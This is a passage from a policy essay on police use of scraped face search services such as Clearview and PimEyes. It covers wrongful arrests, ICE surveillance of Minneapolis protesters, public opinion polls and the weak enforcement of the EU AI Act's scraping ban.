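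Known errors are few compared with the number of searches. *The Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face matches in the United States by January 2025, not all involving Clearview. Police had run 2 million Clearview searches by mid-2024, according to the company. But these are only the known wrongful arrests, and police seldom disclose that they used face search. The newspaper also found 15 departments in 12 states that had arrested people identified by software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. This suggests the true number of wrongful arrests is higher, though nobody knows by how much.

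A correct match can also do harm. In January 2026, a federal agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who was filming immigration officers. Four days later, the Department of Homeland Security opened an investigation into left-wing groups there. Undercover agents attended meetings in churches and libraries and joined private group chats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. investigated left-leaning groups during Minnesota immigration crackdown* (2026). After one church meeting, they noted number plates, obtained the car owners' names and searched social media for pictures of them. In June, prosecutors charged 15 people with interfering with officers, but none of the organisations under investigation.

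A court filing that August revealed that agents had also used Clearview. They uploaded a photograph of one defendant, and the search returned at least a dozen other photographs, including some of people with signs at demonstrations and one of him in a bar. According to FOX 9's *Federal agents used facial recognition tech to compile protestor photos*, the department's reports do not explain why agents wanted these pictures. The defendant's lawyer says that some of them show a stranger with his pregnant wife and young daughter, and that the department's files now link that family to the case.

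The lawyer knows of two uses of AI during the operation and has asked the court to make the government disclose the rest. Three current and former officials had already said that ICE used Clearview in Minnesota, and that the agency used its surveillance tools to track citizens who protested as well as to find immigrants, according to the Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are*. ICE's acting head, Todd Lyons, denied that a database of protesters exists, while the ACLU's Nathan Wessler said outsiders do not know how widely agents use the technology on protesters (NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web* (2026)). Oversight Democrats (2026) demanded the Justice Department's records on the operation by 7 September, but as the House minority they cannot issue subpoenas on their own.

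ICE first used the service in 2020 in child abuse cases, and within six years agents were searching for pictures of a protester. The agents may have stayed within the contract's stated purpose. ICE bought the service partly to investigate assaults on officers, and the department described its targets in Minnesota as "violent opportunists" who attacked federal staff. A purpose that sounds narrow can cover a large protest if the agency decides who counts as a suspect. This is the best reason to distrust a compromise that keeps the database and limits its uses.

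### What the public thinks

Polls show no clear public preference for governments to follow. *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), by the Pew Research Center, found that 46 percent of American adults thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, 27 percent thought it would be bad, and 27 percent were unsure. Most expected that with such use police would find more missing people, and most also expected that police would watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more closely than others.

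In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond Face Value* (2019) reported that about 70 percent of respondents accepted police use of face recognition in criminal investigations, while 55 percent wanted the government to restrict police use. These views are compatible, and together they resemble the AI Act's approach to live cameras. In a survey by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, only 17 percent of respondents were willing to share facial images with public authorities to identify themselves, and 6 percent with private companies.

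The polls are weak evidence of public views on scraping because respondents were asked whether police should use face recognition, not whether a company may copy their family photographs so that police can search them. Someone who imagines a mugshot database may say yes to the first and no to the second. A minister who cites general support for police face search as support for using PimEyes is going beyond the evidence.

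### Unable, uninterested or unwilling

Three explanations fit the weak record of enforcement. Governments may be unable to enforce the limits, may have higher priorities, or may prefer that nobody enforces them. Fines would go unpaid in all three cases, but other evidence can distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot enforce | Authorities act promptly whenever the offender is within reach | Authorities neglect cheap steps that need no foreign help |
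| They do not give it priority | Authorities neglect other AI Act bans in the same way | Authorities enforce the other bans but leave scraping alone |
| They prefer not to | New laws or contracts depend on scraped databases | Lawmakers exclude such suppliers although police want them |

Data protection authorities have failed to stop Clearview mostly because they are unable to. Three of them imposed the GDPR's fixed maximum fine, the Dutch authority imposed a larger one, and Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview. These authorities are legally independent of their governments, and their actions don't suggest that they want to protect the company. Inability is a weaker explanation in the case of PimEyes. According to noyb, Hamburg's authority apparently never checked the addresses on the PimEyes website, which it could have done without a treaty.

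Low priority better explains the inaction of the AI Act's market surveillance authorities. Many countries named theirs late, and none is publicly known to have opened a case over scraping. Enforcement of bans in which police have little interest, such as the one on software that reads employees' emotions at work, will test this explanation. If authorities start fining employers while PimEyes keeps selling subscriptions, a shortage of staff will no longer be enough to explain the lack of action on scraping. Low priority also explains why EU governments have not obtained a treaty on collecting fines, although the GDPR has called for international cooperation since 2018.

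The evidence that governments are unwilling to enforce the ban comes mainly from interior ministries and police. A senior BKA official named PimEyes in parliament as a useful supplier, and the government's drafts would permit such a contract. Officials who want one may sincerely believe that the search is lawful if somebody else built the database, or that catching a terrorist justifies it. But unlike Hamburg's data protection officials, they have a reason to hope that PimEyes stays in business.

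The German bills offer a simple way to test whether Germany wants the ban enforced. The Bundestag could add one sentence allowing police to use only providers that did not build their collections through untargeted scraping. Enforcing it would cost nothing and need no help from Washington or Dubai, because it would bind the German police. It would also rule out every face search service known to cover the open web, which is why the police would probably oppose it.
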